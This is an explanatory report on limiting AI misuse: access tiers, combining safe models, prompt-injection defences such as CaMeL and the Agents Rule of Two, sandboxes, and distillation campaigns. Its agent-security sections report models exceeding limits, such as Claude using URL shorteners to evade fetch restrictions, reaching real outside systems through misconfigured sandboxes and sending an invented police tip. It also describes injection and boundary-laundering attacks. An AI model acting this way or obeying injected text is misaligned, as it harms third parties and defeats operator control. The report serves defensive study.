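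The public release of Fable 5 revealed problems that Glasswing had not. Researchers complained when they learned that Fable passed questions about biology, chemistry and security to an older model, according to pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model*. The US government then found a jailbreak and used export controls to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which was possible only because Anthropic had not published the weights. The government later lifted the ban amid reports that Anthropic had added protections, according to pharmaphorum's *Anthropic launches Claude Science for pharma researchers*. A small group of vetted defenders would probably not have found these problems, because they already had permission to do the work the filters block.

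Outside testers can also learn from a limited release. In October 2026, the testing company Artificial Analysis ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first on its index of general ability, nine points above the model before it, while Google still limited Carbon to selected users. The public therefore had a measure of Carbon's ability before most people could use it. But an index score doesn't show whether the filters would withstand public use.

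Anthropic added two more stages in November 2026. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. As an experiment, it would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research to make later models more capable. The wait should give staff time to notice serious faults before a model helps build its successor.

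The forum group used Mythos for the same length of time, fourteen days, before Bloomberg reported it. A similar problem could easily stay hidden for the whole wait unless someone is looking for it. The pause on general release has no fixed length and ends only when the filters are better. That seems a more useful rule, provided the company decides in advance what counts as better.

### When permitted answers add up

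The discussion so far covers each account on its own, but an attacker may be able to combine harmless answers from a strong model with the output of a weaker model that refuses nothing.

Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt tested whether combining two models makes harmful tasks possible in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2024). They paired a strong model that refused harmful requests with a weak model that was more willing but not good enough to complete the tasks by itself. They gave the strong model only the parts of each task that looked harmless, which it could do without breaking its rules, and the weak model did the rest. On one set of harmful coding tasks, Claude 3 Opus and Llama-2-70B together succeeded 43% of the time, while neither succeeded more than 3% of the time alone.

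In the notation of the design goal, two sources of help *a* and *b* can each stay within the limit, with *R(a)* ≤ *L* and *R(b)* ≤ *L*, and still release more than *L* together. The second source can be a stolen account or an open-weight model on the attacker's own computer. A tier that the developer never changes can therefore release more capability each year, because the open-weight models that an attacker can combine with it keep improving.

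These results come from models more than two years old, so they don't show how often the method would work today. The weaker model would now be far more capable, which might make the strong one's help less necessary, but filters have improved too. A company might notice a suspicious series of questions in one account's logs, but probably not if the attacker spreads them over several accounts or companies.

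Anthropic's finished outputs have a similar problem. A list of flaws and suggested repairs helps the software's owner, but a thief can also use it to find where the software is weak. Someone who steals a customer's account might read its scan results and use an unrestricted model for the rest of the attack. Allowing customers to scan only their own code limits what a dishonest customer can learn, but it doesn't protect an honest customer whose account has been stolen.

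### The defenders left outside

The best argument for tiered access is that it gave defenders a head start. Mozilla used Mythos Preview to find and repair 271 flaws in Firefox, and Anthropic used it to find one that had been in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD for 27 years. Attackers could have searched for the same flaws if the public had received the model on the same day, and the flaws would probably have stayed in place longer if Anthropic had released it to nobody.

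But most defenders didn't get the head start. Anthropic estimated in June, when it was expanding Glasswing to about 200 members, that "hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers, and maintainers" would probably need the most advanced tools. OpenAI's 2,000 organisations and workspaces in September were still a small fraction of that number.

Tiered access often excludes the people with the fewest other defences. Individuals can't apply for the higher tiers, and Daybreak isn't available in every region. Anthropic requires background checks and company-controlled devices for its Red Team tier. A bank will already have these, but a volunteer who maintains a widely used program will not. Anthropic also considers whether a government could force an applicant to hand over its access, so it can refuse a competent defender because of where they work.

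Companies that sell the models now influence which defenders have the best tools, which is why Axios called them kingmakers. OpenAI reduces this power somewhat by preferring objective criteria, though it still writes them. Anthropic selects users more closely, which keeps down the number of dangerous accounts but requires more judgement about who deserves one. Giving more defenders access conflicts with limiting dangerous accounts, since each defender admitted adds an account that attackers could steal.

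Tiered access also has drawbacks for researchers. A biologist with an ordinary account gets answers from a weaker model, even for harmless work, and those who qualify for more access still have to apply and wait. Filters also make mistakes within the tiers, and both companies warn approved users that they may still be refused help with legitimate work.

Restricting a model also helps only temporarily. In June 2026, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. OpenAI, too, thinks advanced cybersecurity abilities are unlikely to stay limited to a few people or organizations. Once attackers can download an equivalent model, the restricted model's refusals hinder only defenders. The benefit of the delay will depend on how many of the flaws found in the meantime people have fixed.

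## Limiting what a hijacked agent can do with its tools

Access tiers limit what each account can ask of a model. But once a company connects the model to tools and lets it work as an agent, an attacker may be able to hijack it without an account, by planting instructions in an email the agent reads.

### Where an agent's power comes from

A language model only produces text. An agent adds a program that finds tool calls in that text, such as requests to send a message or run a command, and carries them out. What those calls can do depends on the agent's permissions: the credentials it holds, the files it can open, the networks it can reach, and the actions it may take without asking. These permissions usually come from the agent's owner, so a mail server or bank can't tell whether the owner wanted a given call. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential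 may give access to a system without establishing which actions are authorised.

The result of each tool call goes into the model's input alongside the user's instructions. Models can't reliably tell the two apart, which makes prompt injection possible. An attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or document, and the agent follows them with the permissions it already has. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) gives the example of an assistant that summarises incoming mail. A spam message contains instructions to gather the private contents of the inbox and forward them to the attacker. The assistant does this with its ordinary tool for sending mail, so the attacker doesn't need a password.

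Training models to ignore such instructions has helped a lot. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, ran 949 attack cases against each of five models that had no other protection. The attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1, 1.5% against Claude Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5. They warn that the last figure does not show immunity, because large-scale testing with attacks adapted to the defences has found weaknesses in every leading model it covered. Even a low success rate is a risk for someone who gets mail from strangers all day. If 100 malicious messages each had an independent 1.5% chance of succeeding, at least one would succeed 78% of the time, so the designer has to plan for a hijacked agent.

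### Narrower permissions

The simplest measure is to apply least privilege to the agent's credentials. Each credential can be limited to one task, such as reading a single mail folder, and can expire after a short time, perhaps an hour. Expiry helps against a thief who copies a credential to use later, but it does little against prompt injection, because the hijacked agent acts immediately, while the credential is still valid.

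A sandbox is an isolated environment, such as a temporary virtual computer, where the agent can reach only the files and programs the operator put there. If the operator creates a new sandbox for each task and deletes it afterwards, a hijacked agent can't read files from other tasks or leave anything behind for the next one.

In Anthropic's experience, sandboxes have failed more often because they were misconfigured than because a model broke out. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a review of recent internal evaluations that found no case of a model breaking through the boundary of its sandbox tooling. The review did find misconfigurations that models had made use of, though none compromised an outside system. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes cases with worse consequences. In four tests built by one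 outside partner, Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. The testers had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet.

One of those incidents happened in January 2026, but Anthropic didn't find it until August because its first search had missed a set of transcripts with internet access. An operator can evidently be wrong for months about which of its sandboxes are closed off from the internet. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found no other cases as severe.

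A list of allowed network destinations limits where an agent can send what it has read. If a site on the list forwards visitors elsewhere, the agent may be able to reach sites that aren't on it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that Claude used URL-shortening services to get around limits in its tool for fetching web pages. An agent can also leak stolen text by writing it into a web address and opening it. Meta suggests that a travel assistant open only addresses that came from trusted sources, and none that it composed itself.

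### One assistant with four tools

Suppose the owner of a small software business has an assistant with access to mail, a calendar, a code repository and payments. In the simplest set-up, one broad credential opens all four. Alternatively, the owner could use four separate agents, each with its own sandbox and a credential limited to its task. An attacker who gets an injection through could then do the following:

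| Tool | With one broad credential | With a task-limited credential |
|---|---|---|
| Mail | Read, delete and send any mail, and reset passwords on other services | Read the past week's mail and write misleading drafts |
| Calendar | See every appointment and cancel any meeting | See this week's appointments and suggest false ones |
| Code | Copy all private code and alter released software | Read one repository and propose a change that a person reviews |
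| Payments | Pay anyone, up to the account balance | Pay existing suppliers, up to $200 a day |

One malicious email gives an attacker everything in the middle column with the broad credential, but only one entry in the last column with limited credentials. The mail agent reads the most text from strangers, but it can't spend money. If hijacked, it could still read a week of messages, but it can't send mail or open web pages, so it could pass them on only in a draft that the owner then sent. A hijacked payments agent could waste $6,000 in a month if nobody noticed, though only on companies the owner already pays. An attacker who hijacks a second agent gains only one more entry.

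This separation makes some ordinary requests harder. If the owner says "pay the invoice that Dana sent", the payments agent needs an amount and an account number from an email. Whatever passes those details to the agent may also pass along the attacker's text.

### Asking a person first

One way to limit what a hijacked agent can do is to have the owner approve each payment. Approval makes most sense for actions that nobody can undo, such as transferring money, publishing a post or deleting a file permanently. It is less useful for drafts, because the owner can quickly discard a bad one.

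Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested how well people do this job. 113 people in the United States who did not work in software supervised a simulated agent through 18 actions. The task required 11 of them, and the other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group approved or refused every action. In a second group, a model let some actions through and referred the rest to the participant. A third group first set their own rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.

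| | Every action | Model refers some | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests for approval | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Time spent, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

Even people who saw every action let through about 40% of the overreach. Setting rules in advance worked worse, mainly because participants put off the decisions. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the overreach they were asked about.

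Approval fatigue, the habit of clicking "allow" after too many requests, doesn't explain these results well, because the two groups with fewer interruptions approved more overreach. Many of the extra actions looked helpful. For example, 30 of the 34 people in the first group agreed to a call to the airport to confirm a flight. The comparison with the third group is less reliable, because Yan added people to that group after the initial random assignment. The study also involved no attacker and lasted about 11 minutes, so it can't show how months of approvals affect someone's attention.

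Evidence from longer use does point to fatigue. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review contributed to 105 of 290 reports of problems with agents and files. In 80 of them, users had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, approving a routine-looking request to run a setup script authorises whatever code the script contains. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cautions that software workers who keep approving requests may be tired or in a hurry rather than growing more trusting. Refusing a request may not stop the agent either, because agents often look for another way to reach the same goal.

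Better wording can't fix every problem with approval requests. According to *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), the information needed to judge an action may not be in the action itself. A $180 payment to a known supplier looks normal unless the owner remembers paying the same invoice yesterday. It therefore seems best to require approval only for a few serious actions and to use other controls for the rest.

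### The Agents Rule of Two

Meta published its Agents Rule of Two in October 2025 to help developers decide when an agent needs supervision. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session:

- A: it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change things or communicate externally.

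The spam attack on the mail assistant needs all three properties. Without A, the malicious text never reaches the agent. Without B, the agent has no private data to steal, and without C, it can't send the data anywhere. If a task needs all three, Meta recommends supervision by a person or some other reliable check. An agent can also switch properties partway through a session. It might browse the web first, then permanently lose its outside connection before it opens internal systems.

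A developer can apply the rule by checking the agent's list of tools, without estimating how often injections succeed. The assistant with one broad credential breaks the rule. The four separate agents can comply, but only by giving up some useful tasks. The code agent works on private code and proposes changes, so it would have to ignore bug reports from strangers, and the payments agent couldn't read Dana's invoice.

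Evoke Security (2025) calls the rule a good starting point but "not enough", because small design choices can greatly increase the risk. It advises companies to map every data source, tool and agent in a workflow. Meta also presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege, and acknowledges that users may approve a warning blindly. Yan's results make blind approval a serious weakness, since the rule relies on human approval for the most dangerous combination of properties.

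An agent with only two of the properties can still do harm. Anthropic disclosed in October 2026 that Claude had submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Claude sent an invented tip to a police department. An agent needs only web access to do that, not private data. Meta says the rule doesn't protect against agents' own mistakes, but an attacker could also tell an agent to send a false tip.

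### Separating the reader from the actor

If the owner's request about Dana's invoice needs all three properties, a designer can still divide them between two models, as Simon Willison proposed in 2023 with the dual LLM pattern. One model plans the work and never sees untrusted text, while the other reads that text and has no tools. In *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind turned this idea into a working system called CaMeL, which also tracks data.

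Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, give a simple example. A user wants the agent to find Bob's email address in a chat channel and send him the message "Meeting at 3pm". CaMeL handles the request as follows:

1. The privileged model sees only the user's request. It writes a short program that reads the channel, extracts Bob's address and sends the message.
2. An interpreter, the software that runs the program, fetches the channel's messages and stores them where the privileged model can't see them.
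3. The quarantined model reads the messages and returns an address.
4. The interpreter labels the address with its sources and with the people who may read it.
5. Before sending the message, the interpreter checks the call against the operator's written policies, and allows or refuses it.

The split between the models protects the choice of actions. Suppose someone posts a message in the channel telling the agent to forward the user's mail. The message may hijack the quarantined model, but the program has no step that forwards mail, and the quarantined model can't add one.

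An attacker could instead post a false address for Bob. The program would then run exactly as planned and send the message to the wrong person. The labels are there to catch this. A value keeps the history of everything that went into it, so the address still counts as coming from the channel after the quarantined model has extracted it. A policy can refuse any recipient that comes from an untrusted source. Another policy can protect private content *x* from reaching the wrong recipient *r*:

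*send*(*x*, *r*) is allowed only if *r* ∈ *readers*(*x*)

If only Ann and Bob may read a document, the agent can't send it to anyone else, whatever instructions the document contains. For Dana's invoice, the policy could require the account number to match the owner's existing record for that supplier.

With CaMeL, a malicious email can still lead to a false summary or affect which branch of the program runs. If the program pays overdue invoices immediately, a false due date can trigger a payment. But the attacker can only choose among actions that the program already contains.

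### When agents pass work to one another

CaMeL was designed for a single agent, but companies increasingly use a coordinating agent that delegates to specialist agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues built such a system with CaMeL on every agent and asked it to send Julie a Slack message summarizing the job applicants. They had planted an instruction in the applicant database to email the data to an outside address.

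The coordinator and the database agent followed their programs. But the coordinator included the summary in its request to the notification agent, which treats such requests as if they came from the user. That agent's privileged model therefore received the planted instruction as trusted text and added a step that emailed the applicants' details to the attacker.

Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. They prove that the weakness exists in any hierarchy of two or more such agents if at least one tool returns untrusted data, assuming only that users can make a reasonable range of requests. Some request will then cause an agent to fetch the untrusted data and use it in an instruction to another agent.

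For the business owner, a malicious email could therefore pass from the mail agent through a coordinator to the payments agent, which would pay with its own valid credential. One injection could then release several entries in the last column of the table instead of one. The $200 cap and the list of suppliers would still hold if the payment system enforces them, because they don't depend on what any agent has read. These limits are useful even when every agent runs CaMeL.

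The researchers' remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives each request between agents two separate parts. One contains trusted instructions, which the receiving agent's privileged model can read. The other contains data that its program can use but its privileged model can't see. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. These are the shares of attacks that succeeded:

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL on each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
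|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Nine of 4,745 attacks got past CaMeL on individual agents, and all nine exploited the gap between agents. An attacker who deliberately targeted that gap would probably succeed more often. No attack got past multi-CaMeL, but zero successes in 949 attempts would still be consistent with a true success rate of up to 0.4%. The better reason for confidence is that its design closes the route all nine attacks took.

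### What the separation costs

CaMeL makes agents less useful. On AssetOpsBench, a test of multi-step professional tasks, it lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across the same five models. The drop was 13.4 points for the two strongest, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL lowered the success rate by another 3.2 points on average, but by less than one point for those two models.

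The loss comes largely from planning without seeing the data. An ordinary agent can open a file, find something unexpected and change its plan, while CaMeL's privileged model has to write the whole program first. It also needs each tool's output format in advance, so Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add those formats to the tool descriptions.

They ran these tests without any policies on what data may go where, and such policies can make an agent less useful. Garby and Gordon (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, report that turning on CaMeL's policy checks halved its usefulness on a set of banking tasks. Their system, LLMbda, is a small programming language for agents in which every value carries a label. It doesn't require a fixed split between two models, and a program can branch or clear a conversation as needed. An agent written in LLMbda did about as well as CaMeL did with its policy checks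 off, even though LLMbda's checks were always on. It resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. If these results extend beyond banking, much of CaMeL's loss of usefulness may be avoidable.

CaMeL is also significantly slower than defences based on prompts or filters, according to *ToolFence* (2026), because its programs are usually longer than ordinary tool requests. It can waste work too, because it checks each call only when the program reaches it. A security agent might spend a long time analysing an alert before finding that it lacks approval to disconnect the affected computer. CaMeLoT, the extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks the complete program before any tool runs. If it finds a path that breaks a rule, it prompts the privileged model to repair the program. The check is designed to overestimate what a loop might do, so it can reject safe programs.

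A 13-point loss seems worth accepting for an agent that reads mail from strangers and can spend money, but not for one that only searches public documents.

### Switching off the internet

A developer can also remove a permission completely, as Anthropic did in October 2026. Its report on Claude's unintended actions covered the police form and the URL shorteners. Claude had also run commands on a server through a basic software flaw, and had worked around restrictions to reach data behind a token or a fee. Although Anthropic said the cases had minimal real-world impact, according to Rijo it switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that new monitoring tools reliably catch such behaviour. Anthropic said the tools had blocked every case in the report.

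The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, has also narrowed this permission and no longer turns on internet access by default. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a security exercise in which Claude Mythos 5 had to get a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, as it normally did at the time, and the usual cybersecurity safeguards were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations.

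The models in these reports exceeded their instructions without being hijacked. Cutting the connection works in either case because it doesn't depend on why the agent misbehaves.

But Anthropic had deliberately left internet access on in some evaluations to grade Claude on real tasks. Without that access, the company will probably learn less about how its models behave on the live web, where customers use them. Monitoring could be a less drastic limit than disconnecting the machine. Anthropic has built a classifier that looks for attempts to probe or escape a test environment, blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Disconnecting the machine is more reliable, because a classifier can miss an attempt, but the operator still has to check that the machine really is disconnected. Nobody had done this in the four tests where Claude reached other organisations'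 systems.

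## How much capability a model's outputs transfer

Someone can gain much of a model's skill by asking it a great many questions and training their own model on the answers. This is called distillation, and the original model is the teacher and the new one the student. It doesn't require stealing the teacher's weights or hijacking an agent that uses it, and it can work even if all the teacher's security controls work as intended.

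### From answers to a trained model

A company that distils a rival's model usually starts with a student that already has general abilities, often an open-weight model. The work then has five stages:

1. The company writes or collects prompts for the skill it wants, such as repairing faulty code.
2. It sends the prompts to the teacher through an API and stores the answers.
3. It filters the answers, for example by discarding programs that fail their tests.
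4. It trains the student to reproduce the remaining answers.
5. It lets the student attempt similar tasks alone and adjusts the weights to favour the attempts that succeed. This is reinforcement learning.

In the fourth stage, the student learns one token at a time. If the teacher answered a prompt *x* with the tokens *y*₁ to *y*ₙ, training changes the student's weights to reduce:

loss = −Σ log *p*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁ … *y*ₜ₋₁)

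Here *p* is the probability the student gave to the token the teacher wrote next. A token adds 4.6 to the loss if the student gave it a 1% chance, but only 0.7 if the student gave it a 50% chance. Training therefore has the most effect where the student would have written something else.

Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open model Olmo 3, explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that "distillation" used to have a narrower meaning. In the method that Hinton, Vinyals and Dean described in 2015, the student model learned to match the probabilities that the teacher model gave to every possible next token. Commercial APIs don't reveal enough of these probabilities for that, so outsiders train on the finished text.

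A small project shows how the first four stages fit together. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents for *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026). In one paper from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translated them with another OpenAI model. They used the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B.

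According to Lambert's *How distillation is used today*, larger data sets for the fourth stage contain around a million prompts. Good prompts are often harder to get than good answers, and the fourth stage is only the start of a long process.

The teacher helps least in the fifth stage, because the student has to learn from its own attempts, and generating them takes most of the computing. A teacher can still supply tasks or grade the student's work. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes rivals using Claude for both. Lambert doubts that grading adds much, because it is unreliable and the best models cost too much to use as graders.

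### Why an ordinary answer can leak capability

Much distillation is legitimate. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones that cost less to run, and academic researchers use outputs from commercial models as training data. Lambert attributes much of the success of Claude Sonnet, which was once ahead of the larger Claude Opus, to good distillation inside Anthropic.

Training a model on another model's outputs isn't illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict customers from using outputs to train competing models. The technique is the same with or without permission, so whether a project is legitimate depends on whether it has permission.

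Distillation is hard for a developer to block because customers pay for the same answers that can be used to train a student model. The answers most useful for training a student model are often harmless, such as well-written programs or sensible plans for using a tool, so a filter that blocks requests for attack code lets them through. Each answer can add a little to *R(c)*, the capability released, without a security breach.

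Anthropic also warns that a student model is unlikely to keep its teacher's safeguards. This matters most when harmless and dangerous skills overlap. If the teacher's filters block virology questions, the student learns little virology from the teacher. But permitted answers about repairing software probably also teach the student to find flaws, and the student's new owner decides what it refuses.

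### The campaigns of 2024 to 2026

The public accusations began in January 2025, just after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1. David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, said OpenAI had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models, as Nolan reported in *DeepSeek used OpenAI’s model to train its competitor using ‘distillation’* (2025). In February 2026, OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, according to Just Security. That month, Google reported an attack involving 100,000 queries to Gemini, according to Lawfare.

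Anthropic gave the most detailed figures. It attributed over 16 million exchanges with Claude, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three Chinese companies:

| Company | Exchanges | Share | Main targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | 0.9% | Reasoning, marking answers, avoiding censored topics |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | 20.5% | Tool use, coding, data analysis, vision |
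| MiniMax | Over 13 million | 78.5% | Coding and tool use by agents |

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies bought it through resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers. Anthropic discovered MiniMax's distillation while MiniMax was still collecting data. MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

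Sixteen million exchanges through 24,000 accounts average about 670 per account, which a busy programmer could reach in a few weeks. To limit 24,000 accounts to a combined 150,000 exchanges, the number DeepSeek made, Anthropic would have had to allow each account only about six in total, which no paying customer would accept. But use per account varied widely. Moonshot used "hundreds" of accounts, so it must have averaged more than 3,400 exchanges on each, and a limit would have affected it sooner.

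In a letter of 10 June 2026, Anthropic attributed 28.8 million exchanges to operators affiliated with Alibaba, according to Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*. The operators used almost 25,000 accounts over 45 days, an average of about 26 exchanges per account per day.

According to ThePrint, by September Anthropic had attributed to Alibaba 151 million exchanges made between May and July. The two periods overlap, so the figures can't be added together. At its peak, this campaign made nearly 3 million exchanges a day through more than 3,500 accounts, or up to about 860 per account. A daily limit of 100 exchanges per account would have cut that traffic by almost 90%, but Alibaba could have restored it with about 30,000 accounts. A per-account limit therefore mainly raises the number of accounts a distiller needs, and one reseller had already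 run 20,000.

Some collection methods avoid such limits more thoroughly. Anthropic alleged that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed their own customers' live conversations to Claude and trained on its replies. These prompts, some containing sensitive information, would have been hard to tell from normal use because real people wrote them. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that companies also bought transcripts from resellers. A distiller that buys transcripts doesn't need to query the model or have an account.

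Constantin's *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (2026) reports that Anthropic had tied more than 23 million exchanges to Moonshot by late November. Most of the activity seems to have involved models below Anthropic's top tier. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) identifies only one distillation case that used Fable or Mythos-class models.

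All these counts come from the company that was copied. Anthropic says it matched accounts to their users through network addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, evidence from other companies. The counts are evidence of what the copying companies collected, but not of how much their models gained from it.

### Dates in the US government's advisory

In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI made a stronger claim in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens since at least late 2024, and call distillation the "critical core" of these companies' model development. They also say DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it leaves out the cost of the data obtained through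 distillation.

The agencies list 12 US models as sources for DeepSeek's R1 and its earlier model, V3. But DeepSeek released the original R1 in late January 2025, before several of these models came out, so those models could not have helped to train it. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 in February 2025. *2025 in artificial intelligence*, an online chronology, dates Claude Sonnet 4 to May and GPT-5 to August, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out on 29 September.

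The agencies may have meant later DeepSeek versions. DeepSeek updated R1 on 28 May 2025, late enough for Claude 3.7 to have contributed, but Sonnet 4 had been out for only six days and could hardly have done so. DeepSeek released V3.2 that December, late enough to have used all four models. But the agencies say DeepSeek did the distilling between late 2024 and mid-2025, before GPT-5 or Sonnet 4.5 was released.

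The list for Moonshot has a similar problem. The agencies say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, but Lambert thinks Fable 5 came out too late to have affected K3 much. The list also includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI had published for anyone to download.

None of this disproves the campaigns, which Anthropic and OpenAI reported separately. The agencies may have combined several rounds of copying into one list, and GPT-4 and GPT-4o, also on the list, were available before R1. But the advisory is poor evidence of how much of the capability of R1, the model that made distillation famous, came from American models.

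### What students have learned from a teacher

The effect on a student is easier to measure when the developer publishes both models. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares R1 with four Qwen2.5 models that learned from it using 800,000 examples of about 5,000 tokens each, or roughly 4 billion tokens in total. AIME and MATH test competition mathematics, and GPQA tests graduate-level science. R1's size here is the number of weights it uses for each token.

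| Model | Size | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student came within ten points of its teacher on every test. Generating its four billion tokens of training data with Claude Mythos 5.2 would cost $160,000 at the current price of $40 per million output tokens, compared with the reported $78 million to train GPT-4.

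Small students kept some skills much better than others. The smallest, with 1.5 billion weights, still solved 84% of the MATH problems but scored only about 34% on GPQA, a four-choice test where guessing would earn 25%. A model that size can learn a method for solving competition problems, but it can't store many facts about chemistry and physics.

These scores include what the Qwen models could already do. To isolate the benefit of distillation, Epoch AI compared the computing used in the students' main training with that of ordinary models with the same scores. It estimated that the students needed several times less computing to match ordinary models on GPQA and at least a hundred times less to match them on MATH. A developer who looked only at the MATH result would greatly overestimate how much of the model's overall capability had leaked.

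Estimates for broad ability are lower and less certain. Olmo 3, which was trained partly by distillation, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens. Epoch AI treats this sixfold saving as an upper limit on what distillation contributed. People comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to the smaller GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, but OpenAI's mini models often do worse on tasks that require recalling many facts. From this patchy evidence, Epoch AI guesses that distillation can reduce the computing needed for broadly similar abilities several-fold, but probably not tenfold. It would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep the same range of abilities.

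An outsider would probably train weaker students than DeepSeek did with R1. DeepSeek had unlimited access to its own model and its complete reasoning traces, while leading companies now hide their models' complete traces from users. Results also vary unpredictably with the choice of teacher. Lambert reports that some teachers have made students worse, and that the strongest model is often not the best teacher.

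The scale of the campaigns could make up for some of this. Lambert estimated that Moonshot and MiniMax collected 150 to 400 billion tokens in the exchanges Anthropic reported in February, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. That is at least 37 times as much text as the R1 students needed. Lambert thought this much data could "meaningfully improve" a model's later training.

Lambert dismissed DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges as negligible for the company's next general model, which seems right. But on the same assumption, the exchanges would contain 1.5 to 4 billion tokens, close to what the R1 students needed. If DeepSeek had used them all to train one skill, they might have improved it noticeably.

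### How much distillation explains

Chinese models have come much closer to American ones since 2023. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations said distillation was only one factor, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

Lambert takes a middle position. In February, he thought Anthropic was right to be concerned but did not consider distillation a crucial factor in the Chinese companies' results. He later argued that it was becoming less important because reinforcement learning now accounts for more of a model's final performance. In his view, distillation helps most when a company enters a field where it has little data, such as advanced physics problems. A few good answers can then give the student model a starting point that would otherwise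 take much longer to reach.

China's government defends distillation as a standard technique. US officials raised the matter with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July 2026. According to a US official, the regulators said they were open to acting where it amounted to intellectual property theft, but they made no concrete commitments. In its documents, the Chinese government encourages distillation to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, but it doesn't tell companies to copy American models.

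The timing fits poorly with the American view. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a report by SCSP, a US think tank on technology and national security, tracks the US lead on an index that combines more than 50 benchmarks. The lead fell from roughly 26 points in September 2023 to roughly 3 in January 2025, then grew to about 9 by November 2025. Most of the narrowing therefore happened before or just as the documented campaigns began, and the gap widened while some of them were under way. Chinese companies may have distilled American models earlier without anyone reporting it, and the gap might have widened further without the campaigns. SCSP cautions that the convergence doesn't show what caused it.

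The best evidence against the view that distillation contributes almost nothing is that some developers reportedly slowed down when it became harder. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early signs that new measures had cut the data distillers collected by 90–99%. The next month, Z.AI missed its planned release date for a flagship model, GLM-5.5. A person familiar with the matter partly blamed stronger safeguards against distillation, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Constantin reports that the safeguards also slowed Moonshot, which began distilling models from Google and Meta instead.

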